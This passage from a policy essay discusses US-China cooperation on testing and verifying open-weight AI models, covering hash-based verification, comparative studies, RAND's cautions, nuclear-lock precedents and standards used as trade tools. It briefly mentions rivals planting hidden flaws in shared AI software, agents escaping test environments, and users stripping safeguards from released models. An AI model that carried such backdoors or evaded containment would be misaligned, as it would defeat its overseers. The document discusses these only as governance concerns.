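Handing over the weights a month early does a developer little harm if it is certain to publish them. But the test is meant to find out whether publication would be safe. If it would be unsafe, the rival government already has a copy of the kind of model that both sides wanted to keep out of circulation.

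A hash could get around part of this difficulty. The developer would run the agreed tests itself, then give the foreign laboratory the results and a hash of the model's weights. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash. After the developer published the model, the laboratory would check that the weights matched the hash and repeat the tests. This would catch a developer that had lied about the results or published a different model from the one it tested. The check could only deter cheating, since the laboratory would discover it after the release, and it would not cover models that the developer never publishes.

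Each country may eventually know a lot about its own laboratories. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, and can require security assessments before launch. The independent evaluators that Amodei proposed would have roughly the same access as an employee. The analyst Poe Zhao says the main difference is "who gets access, and when". Neither system would give the other country access, so each government would still have to trust the other country's inspectors or evaluators.

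Checking unreleased models directly would take far more work than the joint test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how Washington and Beijing could verify compliance with a bilateral deal, and assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 ways of checking large-scale development and use, and groups them into six layers, each with a mechanism for every part of the task. It also lists unsolved research problems. Loke and Casper's claim that no special infrastructure is necessary therefore applies only to models people can already download.

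### Agreeing on what to test for

Two laboratories with identical files may still disagree about which behaviour is dangerous. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They read the documents in the original languages, labelled 430 passages by risk or policy, and graded how closely the two countries agreed on each subject.

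| Agreement | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and others together |
| Moderate | Failures in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluating models; simulated attacks on models; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
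| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; trial schemes |

The middle row covers dangerous capabilities, the subject most relevant to open models. Both countries wanted tests, but of different things. A Chinese think tank with government ties tested models' answers about hazardous chemicals under the same heading as gambling and pornography, which treats the problem as forbidden content. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much a model adds to what someone could already do with the internet. A model could pass a test for forbidden content by refusing every question on a list of banned topics, and still give a skilled chemist a lot of help.

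The study is a better guide to the two governments' views in early 2024 than to their views today. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages come from Biden's order, which Trump has rescinded. Official Chinese guidance has since covered more of the dangers that worry American researchers, so the two countries may now be closer to agreement on dangerous capabilities than the table suggests. Companies also wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the 189 American ones, so the study partly compares Chinese companies with the American government.

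Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways of keeping models from criminals and terrorists, and that standards organisations handle the reliability of commercial products. They caution that the subjects the countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

Even if both governments agree that an AI capability is dangerous, neither will necessarily give it up. Werbach points out that AI that can find unknown software flaws or persuade people to become spies threatens a country when its enemies have it, but is also useful to that country's own armed forces and intelligence services. Both governments could want to keep such a model from the public while each wants one for itself.

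### What cooperation could give away

Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks to rivals of working together on four areas of safety research. Joint work might advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

| Area of research | Pushes AI forward | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harm |
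|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Ways of verifying claims | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Testing models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and they don't cover the benefits of each area. Protocols have the best ratings because they mostly contain what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident, which the incident channel still lacks, would fall into this category.

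Verification can limit how much technology is given away because the two sides can decide in advance what they will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly unarmed aircraft over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. However, a rival that helps design a checking system might build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying people to find flaws.

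The joint test is the most obvious first project for open models, but it belongs to the third row, so it is not the least risky. Testers look for techniques that get the best performance from a model, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may also contain expertise that a government wants to keep secret. Open weights remove one concern, because neither laboratory needs special access to the other country's model. The laboratories could reduce the other concerns by first testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which reveals less than testing how well it can hack.

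RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether. It gives examples of safety techniques that can serve other purposes. Training a model towards answers that people rate highly can teach it to respect freedom or to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of a model's hacking skill can be used to train models to hack better. Research into how models work internally has, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs, which especially help developers who are short of chips.

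Safer AI could also encourage riskier uses. RAND compares this to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. If China's armed forces trusted a slightly more reliable model enough to use it in weapons, the overall danger might rise.

RAND would prefer talks on risk management, warning thresholds, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. The United States might learn as much as it shared, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American techniques anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up.

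That reply has some force for unpublished methods but very little for published techniques. A general rule against technical subjects would also exclude research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly safe. It makes more sense to ask what new knowledge the other side would gain from each project. A method for comparing hashes would easily pass that test, but a collection of the best ways to make a model hack would not.

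American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety, though their governments have not settled this question. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and has stayed ahead since. Their figures leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, and most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Some specialists in the two countries therefore already know each other's work. This doesn't show that governments could safely share tests for weapons knowledge, because academics mostly collaborate on work they intend to publish.

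### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s, American officials shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines the case in his 2024 article "Keep your enemies safer". Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on his research, write that both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing an accidental war. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

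RAND reports that American officials didn't share the locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at a higher state of readiness. A lack of earlier contact also made cooperation with China and Pakistan harder, whereas American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before. RAND concludes that the United States should get to know Chinese AI specialists now, even if it has nothing to share with them yet.

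One encouraging feature of the precedent is that American officials could benefit without inspecting Soviet weapons, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to prevent an unauthorised launch. Similarly, a developer will want to use some of the AI safety methods it receives, such as ways to protect unreleased weights from theft or stop an agent from leaving its test environment.

The comparison fits open models less well. The Soviet Union kept its weapons and wanted the locks on them. Once a developer publishes a model, the person who most needs to be stopped has a private copy and a strong motive to remove its safeguards. Many AI safeguards are also part of the training that makes a model useful, so they are harder to explain without revealing some of that training. The precedent therefore supports sharing methods for controlling models before release more than it supports relying on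 safeguards afterwards.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a closer Cold War parallel to the joint test. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out methods for checking limits on nuclear tests. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this helped the two governments make progress on arms control. A joint test of an open model could help in the same way by showing which measurements both sides trust before they have to rely on them in an agreement.

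Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries' nuclear cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States was far ahead and China was a latecomer eager to learn. In AI the gap is only months, so American officials have more reason to worry that they will lose their lead by sharing a technique, but they also have more to learn from China.

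Successful cooperation also may not last, even when the two countries share an interest. Neither wants terrorists to get nuclear material, and they jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports in NTI (2026) that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on the subject, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

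### Standards as trade weapons

A country could also use a safety standard to keep out a competitor's products, a temptation that Loke and Casper acknowledge. To prevent favouritism, World Trade Organization rules ask countries to use international standards instead of their own. Bucknall and colleagues write that this has given Chinese actors cover to impose telecommunications standards on foreign companies in China, when those standards suited the Chinese actors and had been pushed through largely by them. But they consider such misuse exceptional and say that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

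Suppose a standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of 200 dangerous requests. An American model refuses 192 and passes, while a Chinese one refuses 187 and fails. The difference is small enough that another run might reverse the results. Yet a government could use the first run to ban the Chinese model. Openness helps because the Chinese developer can rerun the test, publish the results and show how uncertain the verdict was.

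Rerunning a test doesn't expose a rule that is unfair by design. If a standard required safeguards to survive retraining, open models would generally fail, while closed ones could pass because outsiders don't have the weights needed to retrain them. A Chinese standard that graded models on their answers about Chinese history would also shut out American models. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest leaving commercial standards to the standards organisations. This would keep military secrets out of the discussion, but a country has the most to gain from a biased rule when it applies to commercial products.

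The two countries could limit the problem by testing only for dangers that both recognise, such as help with biological weapons, and by applying the same test to both countries' models. They could also agree that when a model fails, the developer and defenders are warned, but trade is not automatically affected. Each government could still ban the model, but it would have to defend that decision as its own. This standard would be weaker than one that kept every failing model off the market, but it would give Beijing less reason to treat the test as an attack on its industry.
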